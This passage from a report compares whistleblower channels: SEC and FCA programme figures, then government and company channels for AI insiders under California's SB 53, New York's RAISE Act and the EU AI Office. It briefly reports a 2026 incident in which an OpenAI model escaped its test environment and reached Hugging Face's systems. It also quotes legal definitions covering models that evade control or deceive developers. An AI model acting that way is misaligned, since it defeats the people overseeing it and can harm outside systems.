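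The SEC's inquiries also helped Madoff. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant potential investors that the SEC had examined his firm. This is stronger evidence of reassurance than anything in the Wells Fargo case, because people risked their savings partly because an official check had found nothing. When people invested after May 2000, the SEC already had a correct explanation of the fraud.

### What Congress changed in 2010

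At the time, the SEC could pay rewards only for tips about insider trading. Kotz reported in March 2010 that it had paid a total of $159,537 to five people in about twenty years. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, which replaced this scheme with a new one and created an office within the SEC to run it.

The SEC must now pay eligible people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The awards in each case must total 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The information can come from a person's own analysis as well as from inside knowledge, so an outsider like Markopolos could qualify.

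When a case ends with penalties above the threshold, the SEC posts a notice and people have 90 days to claim an award. Staff recommend a decision, and the Commission makes the final order. If the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent unless the claimant behaved badly or gave little help. In larger cases, it weighs the importance of the information and how much the person helped investigators. It may also pay more to people who first used their company's internal channel, although using that channel is optional.

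Paying insiders a percentage of the penalty could tempt them to wait while a fraud grows. To discourage this, the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and it did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced another four awards because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Insiders can file anonymously if a lawyer submits the report for them, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays. The Act also lets people sue an employer that retaliates. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that this protection covers only those who have reported to the SEC. An employee who has told only the company must rely on the older, generally weaker protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A cautious insider therefore has a reason to report to the SEC even if the company would have fixed the problem.

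### Tips from two people

Tips to the SEC rose from about 3,000 in fiscal 2012 to 12,322 in fiscal 2022, according to Kölbel, and then doubled to 24,980 in two years. Two people account for all of the later rise, so it is not evidence of a surge of confidence in the programme. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, separates their tips from everyone else's for 2023 and 2024, and the SEC's latest report does so for 2025.

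| Fiscal year (ends September 30) | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,322 | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 7,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | About 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

In 2024, two people together sent the SEC almost 40 tips a day. The total number of tips grew by 36 percent that year, while the number from everyone else stayed about the same. In 2025 the total rose by only about 8 percent, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

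Even the corrected figure is a poor count of insiders, because anyone can send a tip. The most common subjects in 2025 were market manipulation (28 percent) and fraud in the sale of investments (27 percent), which traders and cheated investors can often spot from outside. Company accounts and disclosures, which insiders are better placed to judge, made up 11 percent. Tipsters chose these categories themselves, so if the percentages include the 12,000 tips from two people, they may mostly reflect those two people's choices.

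### Awards and penalties

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 cases. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* calls the fall alarming and gives a total of $600 million for 2023. However, a single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. Annual totals depend on whether a few very large cases finish that year, and the number of people rewarded hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

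The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims that it decided in the last three months of 2025, the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A government shutdown took up almost half of that quarter, which may partly explain the lack of awards. By August 2026 the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Whistleblower Network News, which nevertheless describes the average award as a historic low. These figures don't obviously support that description, since they average about $3.5 million per person, compared with $1.25 million in 2025. A few very large awards may be raising the average while most awards are small.

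In 2025 awards fell, but the number of tips from everyone else grew. The figures for that year show no sign that lower awards discourage reporting, although advocates of the programme warn that they will and may turn out to be right. Awards also lag behind tips by years, because the SEC must finish the case and collect the money first. A low total in 2025 therefore reflects old cases more than how the SEC is treating new reports.

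The latest annual report doesn't say how much money tips helped the SEC recover. Awards are between 10 and 30 percent of what the SEC and other authorities collect, so $60 million in awards implies that they collected roughly $200 million to $600 million. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because most awards were small enough for the 30 percent presumption to apply. From the programme's start up to fiscal 2022, the SEC counted over $6 billion in penalties ordered in cases where it rewarded someone, and said that more than $1.5 billion had been or would be returned to harmed investors.

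The individual cases are better evidence that reports changed what the SEC did. One person received about $2 million for information that alerted the SEC to a possible ongoing fraud and caused it to open an investigation. A group shared about $12 million because its evidence widened an existing investigation and added charges. Some members of the group had suffered hardship for reporting. Another person explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff draft subpoenas, but had received nothing when the order was issued because the SEC had collected no money.

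### How many tips lead to anything

The SEC's report does not include the number of tips that led to an investigation. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025, nearly six times as many as it rewarded. But these denials were of claims for money, and many claimants apply for a share in cases unrelated to their tips. The SEC permanently barred five people for repeated frivolous claims.

The best-known estimate is that 80 to 85 percent of reports have no consequences. Kölbel gives this range when discussing the SEC's programme, and takes it from calculations in a 2014 paper by Andrew Call and colleagues. The SEC has not published such a rate. The programme began in 2011, so the paper can cover at most its first three years, when the SEC received only a few thousand tips a year. The estimate does not cover later years with 15,000 or 27,000 tips, and the SEC may now do better or worse.

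The share of tips that earn an award is far smaller, at roughly 0.3 percent (48 people in a year with about 15,000 ordinary tips). The share that have some useful effect must be higher, because a tip may lead to a penalty below $1 million or help to close an inquiry into an innocent firm, and some people who deserve an award never apply. The SEC's figures do not show how much higher.

The evidence is better for cases that reach enforcement. In a 2018 study, Call and colleagues matched government records of employees' allegations with US enforcement actions for misleading accounts. Proceedings involving a whistleblower began sooner and ended in higher fines and longer prison sentences.

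The enforcement actions in the study went back to the 1970s, so most of them predate Dodd-Frank and cannot show what the SEC's awards add. Insiders may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would lead to heavier penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for the size and type of misconduct, but an insider may know things about the seriousness of a case that a database does not record. Still, proceedings started faster, as one would expect if insiders gave investigators evidence that they would otherwise have had to search for.

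### How the FCA uses reports

Unlike the SEC, the FCA publishes a breakdown of outcomes for all the reports it closes. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,375 reports, 22 percent more than the year before, and closed 1,252, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). It also publishes quarterly figures. The latest that include outcomes cover April to June 2026 and come from Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*.

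| Outcome of closed reports | Year to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action to manage harm | 59 (5%) | 56 (14%) |
| Action to reduce harm | 464 (37%) | 114 (29%) |
| Informed the FCA's work | 662 (53%) | 193 (49%) |
| Did not indicate harm | 43 (3%) | 14 (4%) |
| Other, such as duplicates | 24 (2%) | 18 (5%) |
| All closed reports | 1,252 | 395 |

Significant action includes prosecuting or fining a firm, restricting what it may do, and ordering a review by an outside expert. Action to reduce harm includes visiting a firm, asking it for information, or making it attest that it follows the rules. The FCA adds the two together and says 42 percent of closed reports led to direct action.

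The FCA's figure combines follow-up with corrective action. This may be part of why its record looks far better than that of Germany's reporting office, which knew of seven measures from 2,212 reports. A request for information only checks an allegation, and the firm may reply that nothing is wrong. An attestation is only the firm's own word, and an expert's review, though expensive and intrusive, is still a form of investigation. The number of reports that ended in a correction could therefore be lower than the 59 classed as significant, or considerably higher if many firms changed their practices after a visit.

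The FCA took significant action in almost as many cases between April and June 2026 as in the whole of the previous year, but the share of reports that led to direct action of either kind rose only from 42 to 43 percent. The FCA may have begun to act more forcefully on the same kinds of report, or a few large cases may have closed at once, since a single action against a firm could settle many reports about it.

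The number of new reports to the FCA continues to increase. The FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2* (2026) records 333 for April to June, and Rhodes (2026), in *Andrew Gething Links FCA Whistleblowing Rise to 36.5% Surge*, gives 414 for the next three months, a rise of 24 percent. The surge in the title covers only allegations under the Consumer Duty, a rule that firms must aim for good results for ordinary customers.

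### What "informed our work" can hide

The largest category holds reports that, in the FCA's words, assisted its "harm prevention work" but led to no direct action. There is a separate category for reports that did not indicate harm, which suggests that many of these 662 did indicate it. Elsewhere in the same annual report, however, the FCA explains that a report can inform its understanding even if it lacks enough information or raises no regulatory issue. The category could therefore include at least four kinds of report:

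- a vague warning that nobody could check;
- a complaint about conduct that breaks no rule;
- one of several reports that together persuaded the FCA to examine a firm;
- a serious and accurate warning that an official read and filed.

The third would be a success. The individual reports at Wells Fargo would have been most useful if someone had combined them, and a regulator that does this well might take no direct action on most reports. The fourth would be a failure like the one that let Madoff continue. The SEC could have said that Markopolos's letters informed its work, and the bank examiners who asked Wells Fargo about 700 complaints in 2010 could have said the same of those complaints.

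The insider usually cannot tell which of these happened. The FCA sends a letter when it closes a case, but *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2025 Q4* says the FCA's reviews usually involve confidential information that it may not share. The law protects firms that have done nothing wrong, and an insider who knew of an investigation could reveal it. But the FCA could still publish how many of the 662 reports concerned a firm it later acted against.

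The FCA still discloses more than some other regulators. According to Finance Magnates, Cyprus's securities regulator does not publish comparable numbers of reports or actions.

### Criticism of the FCA in October 2026

The table also leaves out how the FCA treats the people who report. This became a public controversy after Simon Andriesz, a former managing director at the brokerage BGC Group, died by suicide in September 2026. According to *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss* (Norman, 2026), Andriesz had accused the American and British authorities of failing to hold BGC to account or protect him from retaliation. The FCA had earlier apologised for giving him misleading information about how he would qualify for legal protection.

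Criticism of how the FCA handles whistleblowers dominated its annual public meeting on October 6, according to Investment Week's *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism* (2026). A group of MPs called for an independent investigation the same day, according to Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower’s death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator* describes calls for an external inquiry and for the FCA's chair to resign.

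A week later the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was important to reflect on how the FCA had communicated with Andriesz. He said whistleblowing was some of the FCA's most sensitive work and sometimes required difficult decisions, and he pointed to improvements in the feedback the FCA gives. The FCA had answered earlier critics similarly, saying that the allegations were "historic" and that it had since improved how it manages cases, in a statement quoted in a request for information it published (FCA, 2026).

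The FCA's non-executive directors commissioned a review, and one of them, Lea Paterson, is leading it. According to EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026), she will examine whether the FCA met its legal duties and followed its own procedures when it dealt with Andriesz's reports, including his concerns about retaliation, from 2017 or earlier until 2026. The final report is due in spring 2027.

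Paterson may well be rigorous, but she sits on the board of the organisation under review, as the Wells Fargo directors did. The FCA handled an earlier controversy in the same way. Its chair, Ashley Alder, had forwarded e-mails that named two people who had complained about the FCA. Uhlig reports in *FCA chair cleared of wrongdoing amid whistleblowing controversy* that the FCA's senior independent director cleared Alder of wrongdoing in 2024, although Alder had not followed the whistleblowing policy. Insiders deciding whether to trust the FCA with their names would find an external reviewer more convincing.

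For now, many people trust the FCA. In the year to March 2026, 68 percent of those who reported gave their contact details. The FCA takes this as a sign of strong trust in its ability to protect them. It may be right, but some probably identified themselves because they wanted an answer or hoped for legal protection. The figure also predates the controversy.

### What money, lawyers and powers add

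The SEC's 0.3 percent is based on people it has paid and the FCA's 42 percent on reports it has used, so comparing the two figures is almost no help in judging which regulator listens better. The SEC receives roughly ten times as many tips as the FCA, even excluding the two prolific senders, but it oversees a much larger market and takes tips from the general public.

British regulators have long doubted that paying whistleblowers would help. In 2014 the FCA and the Bank of England's banking supervisor told Parliament that they had found no evidence that incentives increase the number or quality of reports. But according to Whistleblower Network News, a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that awards do encourage people to report.

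Priya Dave, a lawyer who used to work at the FCA, argued in MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025* that reporting offers too much risk for too little reward. Dave was not surprised that reports had fallen that quarter, since only 3 percent had led to significant action. Reports have since risen from 281 to 414 a quarter without any payment, so evidently they can increase without it. Payment might still matter to senior people with well-paid careers to lose, who are also the most likely to know about a large fraud.

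An award can also pay for a lawyer. Many American lawyers take these cases for a share of the award and earn nothing if the SEC pays nothing. This gives them a reason to turn away weak cases and to organise the evidence in strong ones so that a busy official can use it. Markopolos had to persuade the SEC's staff on his own, and some of them held his manner and motives against him.

The lawyer also solves much of the problem that Germany's office has with anonymous insiders who never answer its questions, because the SEC can call the lawyer of an anonymous American insider. Since the SEC investigates reports itself, it can ask the lawyer a question, check the answer against documents it has subpoenaed and then ask another, without sending the insider's name to a different authority. A channel that pays no awards could offer the same help by funding independent lawyers for insiders.

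Both regulators have legal powers to act on this evidence. The SEC can demand records, take a company to court and recover money for investors. The FCA can restrict a firm's business or remove a manager's approval to work, sometimes before customers lose anything. The Madoff case shows the limits of such powers, because the SEC could have demanded proof of his trades at any time but did not. Dodd-Frank gave people a better reason to send warnings like Markopolos's, but it could not ensure that the officials who read them would understand options trading.

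### Why fraud suits a paid programme

Awards are workable for fraud partly because it leaves invoices, e-mails and trading records, so an investigator can confirm a report without relying on the insider's opinion. The loss is also already in dollars, which gives the court a basis for the penalty and the SEC a basis for the award. And offenders pay for the awards, through a fund that the SEC fills with penalties. The fund still held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025 after paying out $170.2 million during the year, mostly for awards made earlier.

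These features also mean that the programme rewards reports that lead to punishment more reliably than reports that prevent harm. Someone who reports a fraud on its first day may save investors a lot of money, but the SEC pays nothing if the penalty is less than $1 million. Someone who reports the same fraud after it has grown could receive a large award, even with a deduction for delay. Awards might prevent harm indirectly by deterring other firms from misconduct, although Kölbel considers the evidence for this preliminary.

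The scheme suits physical dangers even less well. If the technician at the brake manufacturer reports the copied test results and the company recalls the brakes, nobody is hurt and there may be no penalty for the technician to share. The SEC could act only if the company had misled its investors about the brakes, and it would then be punishing the misleading statement. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about the AI developer OpenAI likewise had to be about the agreements that OpenAI made its staff sign rather than the safety of its models.

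## Government channels open to AI insiders

In 2024, staff at an AI developer took their concerns to the government through a channel designed for securities fraud. Since then California has given some AI staff the right to report dangers to its Attorney General, the EU has opened a dedicated reporting tool, and New York has invited AI workers to use an existing portal. Officials can receive a warning through any of these channels, but few have to act on it. No published figures show how many AI reports officials have received, investigated or acted on through any of them.

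### The complaint to the SEC about OpenAI

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

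Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* notes that whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a complaint with the SEC in July. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, so the SEC could punish the alleged breach. On July 22 five senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand information.

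The complaint may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company had already backed down on the non-disparagement terms in response to press coverage. More than two years later, no official outcome is publicly known. The SEC investigates in private, so it may have closed the matter or still be working on it, but a large penalty would have become public.

### Who can report to California's Attorney General

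California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. Staff who see a danger at a developer below that threshold have no rights under the Act.

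Under SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, what employees may report depends on their job. "Covered employees" are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Other employees are protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law, including SB 53 itself. Staff may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. The Act doesn't protect them if they go public, even when the danger is imminent.

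It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the phrase could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are probably excluded, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that lawmakers also cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. People at these organisations don't depend on the developer for their careers, but a non-disclosure agreement can still stop them from telling a regulator what they found. Winshell also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

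The danger must be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
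- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the second item, however much damage it does. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths also falls below the threshold, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers serious harm to even one person. The threshold probably deters reports less than the uncertainty about whether a risk meets it. An engineer can rarely estimate how many people a new model might hurt, yet has to do so before knowing whether the law protects the report. The Act reduces this problem somewhat by requiring only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

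A 2026 incident showed how narrow SB 53 is. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Its definitions suggest why, since loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that settling for its narrower scope had been a mistake.

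### What the Attorney General must do with a report

Covered employees can use a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General ran before SB 53. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General must keep calls confidential and refer them to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. LawAI still criticises SB 53 for adding no confidentiality or anonymity requirements for external reports.

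The duty to refer works only if an appropriate authority exists. If a company has broken SB 53, the Attorney General can sue. If a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A covered employee could therefore make an accurate, fully protected report of a catastrophic danger that no official has clear power to stop.

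SB 53 does not require anyone to investigate an insider's report. The Attorney General "may" send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to find out what happened to them.

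A report that a company has broken its own promises is more likely to lead to action. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will check every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and an engineer learns that the company skipped the check. Any employee may report this, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework never promised the check, the engineer can report only the danger, and the Attorney General may have nothing to enforce. As with the civil-rights rules that Edelman studied, companies partly decide what compliance means. The maximum penalty is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

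Someone in the Attorney General's office also has to understand the report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier developers, run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower organisation's survey may be unusually worried. Still, their doubts were reasonable, because the state had very little AI expertise. The Attorney General's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

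### New York's incident reports and its portal for AI workers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whistleblower Network News described an earlier version that would have protected employees who reported problems. But the bill that rewrote the Act, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no whistleblower clause.

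Insiders can still send reports under the Act as members of the public. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, which the Act defines almost exactly as California does. The office must review the incidents that developers report, but it only "may review" those that the public reports. California's Office of Emergency Services has the same choice about public reports. Neither office therefore has to read an engineer's report of an incident that a company has concealed, even though insiders are most needed when the company has not reported the incident itself.

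This kind of report also usually comes too late to prevent harm, because most critical safety incidents involve a death, an injury or other damage that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The Attorney General can sue over violations of the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The financial services office must consider sending incident reports to the Attorney General but can decide not to. An insider who wants to be sure the Attorney General receives a report can use the Attorney General's own whistleblower portal.

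In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices to the state. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints from employees of companies that may be skirting state law. The invitation was open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge, and people can report anonymously, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The invitation did not name a company or an investigation.

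James asked about unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, but the powers her office listed all concern breaches of the law. They cover fraud, hacking, privacy and the SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable care of personal data. The RAISE Act's duties don't begin until January, so the office must rely on these older laws until then. After that, it will be able to act on the same kind of broken promise that California's Attorney General can.

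New York offers insiders better general protection than California. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. But the major Western AI developers are based in California, so many of the people with the most important information may not have New York employment rights. They could send a report to the portal, but California's weaker rules might let their employer punish them for it.

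James has since assigned more staff to the subject. On November 17 she announced an AI unit that will enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects. These are familiar subjects for a consumer-protection office, but it is less clear whether the unit will be able to judge a report that a model can help build a biological weapon. The financial services office has also opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

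Other states may pass similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting.

### The EU AI Office's tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool for insiders at the end of November 2025. People with a professional connection to these providers, or to providers of certain other AI systems, can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, a much wider group than California's covered employees. People with no such connection can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

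According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an insider can report harmful practices or other violations of the AI Act to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. Through a secure inbox, the AI Office can ask questions and the insider can follow the report's progress. The inbox could reduce a problem at Germany's federal reporting office, where staff often could not pass on a report because its anonymous sender never answered. Unlike the German office, the AI Office can also enforce the law itself, without sending the report to another authority. However, the Commission sets no deadline for progress updates and gives no figures on the tool's use.

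People who used the tool in its first eight months lacked the EU's protection against retaliation. The Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act only since August 2, 2026, the date announced in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's strong encryption. Encryption protects a report only in transit, so an employer who recognises the facts in it could still retaliate against the engineer who sent it.

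The Directive lets insiders choose freely between internal and external channels and sets deadlines for replies, and both rules now cover reports of AI Act breaches. The deadlines bind employers and member states' authorities, but not the AI Office. An insider may therefore have a stronger right to an answer from a national authority that knows little about frontier models than from the AI Office, which supervises those models.

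The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, a few days before whistleblower protection began. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The delay does not appear to change the date for whistleblower protection, but it reduces what people can usefully report. Until the new dates, an insider who sees a high-risk system without the required safeguards may have no violation to report, because the duties do not yet apply. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers' staff, are separate from those for high-risk systems.

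### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. The bill doesn't require a minimum level of harm, such as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, so courts have experience with the standard.

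In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That bill usually passes, so it was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. But on July 14 Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. By late August Congress had passed none of the three.

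Sayidali and colleagues argued that month that Congress should pass these protections and widen them. They praised the proposals for protecting both internal and external reports and for barring contracts that force staff into private arbitration. But they said the proposals still miss some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet, and that Congress could address these with tools it already uses in other industries. One of their examples is an OpenAI safety executive dismissed in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, colleagues who cannot tell whether the dismissal was retaliation may stay silent.

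There are reasonable arguments for a narrower law. LawAI notes that one advantage of California's limit to covered employees is that people responsible for assessing risks are likely to make better-informed reports. A wider law would also give officials more trade secrets and details of security flaws, which is the concern behind California's instructions on forwarding reports. These are better reasons to handle reports carefully than to leave contractors and other knowledgeable staff unprotected, since officials can set aside poor reports but have nothing to investigate if staff are too afraid to report.

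German case handlers objected to accepting reports of lawful misconduct because no authority could act on them, and this objection is harder to answer. Grassley's standard would protect an engineer who warned the government about a lawful but dangerous model, but it would not give any agency the power to delay the model's release. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could even remove a channel, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Ganz and Koch warned that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would take away insiders' new ability to speak up.

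### Which duties require action, and when figures are due

A law can require officials to receive a report, to read it or to do something about it. For reports from AI insiders, most of the duties stop well before action:

| Recipient | Must | May | First yearly figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Refer hotline calls to an appropriate authority | Forward reports; sue over violations | From January 1, 2027 |
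| California Office of Emergency Services | Review incidents that developers report | Review incidents that the public reports | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York financial services office | Review incidents that developers report; consider telling the Attorney General | Review incidents that the public reports | From January 1, 2028 |
| New York Attorney General's portal | No duty specific to AI reports | Investigate; sue over violations | No date set |
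| EU AI Office | Keep reports confidential | Enforce the AI Act | No date set |
| National authorities in the EU | Acknowledge, follow up and give feedback | Depends on national powers | No date set for publication |

Only the Directive requires the recipient of an insider's report to follow it up. But its incomplete yearly statistics will show little about AI, because member states do not have to count reports about AI separately from those about food or banking.

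The two offices that collect incident reports will publish figures on incidents but not on the insiders who report them. New York's figures could show that the office reviewed ten incidents without showing whether employees reported any that their companies had not. The California Attorney General's yearly summary is the only publication on the list that must specifically cover reports from AI insiders.

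That summary could omit a good deal. It must contain anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has "reviewed". It need not include unopened reports, or a report from a software engineer outside the covered group, even if that report exposed a serious violation. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. Because so few companies are above the threshold, this could exclude almost everything except a total. The Act requires the Attorney General to send the summary to the Legislature and the governor, but does not separately require its publication.

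## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An AI company can delay a dangerous model without waiting for a regulator to find the legal power to stop it, so an internal channel could prevent harm faster than any government office if the people who receive reports are willing to act on them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run such a channel, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for theirs. No leading developer publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them.

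### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

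The one exception is that if a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. But the Act does not forbid sharing it, so this clause would not stop a chief executive from reading a complaint about themselves.

These duties address two faults seen elsewhere. Wells Fargo gave its directors counts of sales violations buried in long packages, whereas an AI developer must give its directors the reports themselves. Several companies in Soltes's study refused to share the outcome of an investigation, but a large AI developer must tell the insider what action it took.

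The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator. LawAI points out that it also doesn't define a "reasonable" process. A company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom an employee might accuse. The Act doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI thinks companies could probably do so, especially if they open the channel only to the small group of covered employees.

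An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the Act if the company identifies them and retaliates.

Employees who do qualify have a fairly strong position in court. They must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The state's own penalty is much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine for breaking California's whistleblower rules at $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large developer.

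As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer. Other developers may have been running their channels voluntarily.

### OpenAI's separate procedure for safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader than SB 53. It applies to contractors as well as employees, and it invites them to report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. They don't have to show that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken a law. The policy's examples include new risks from a model's capabilities and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks.

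Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The Compliance team runs it and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. What happens next depends on whether the team treats the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Usually within 2 business days | No time given |
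| Method | Investigators gather documents and interview people | Compliance staff consult experts |
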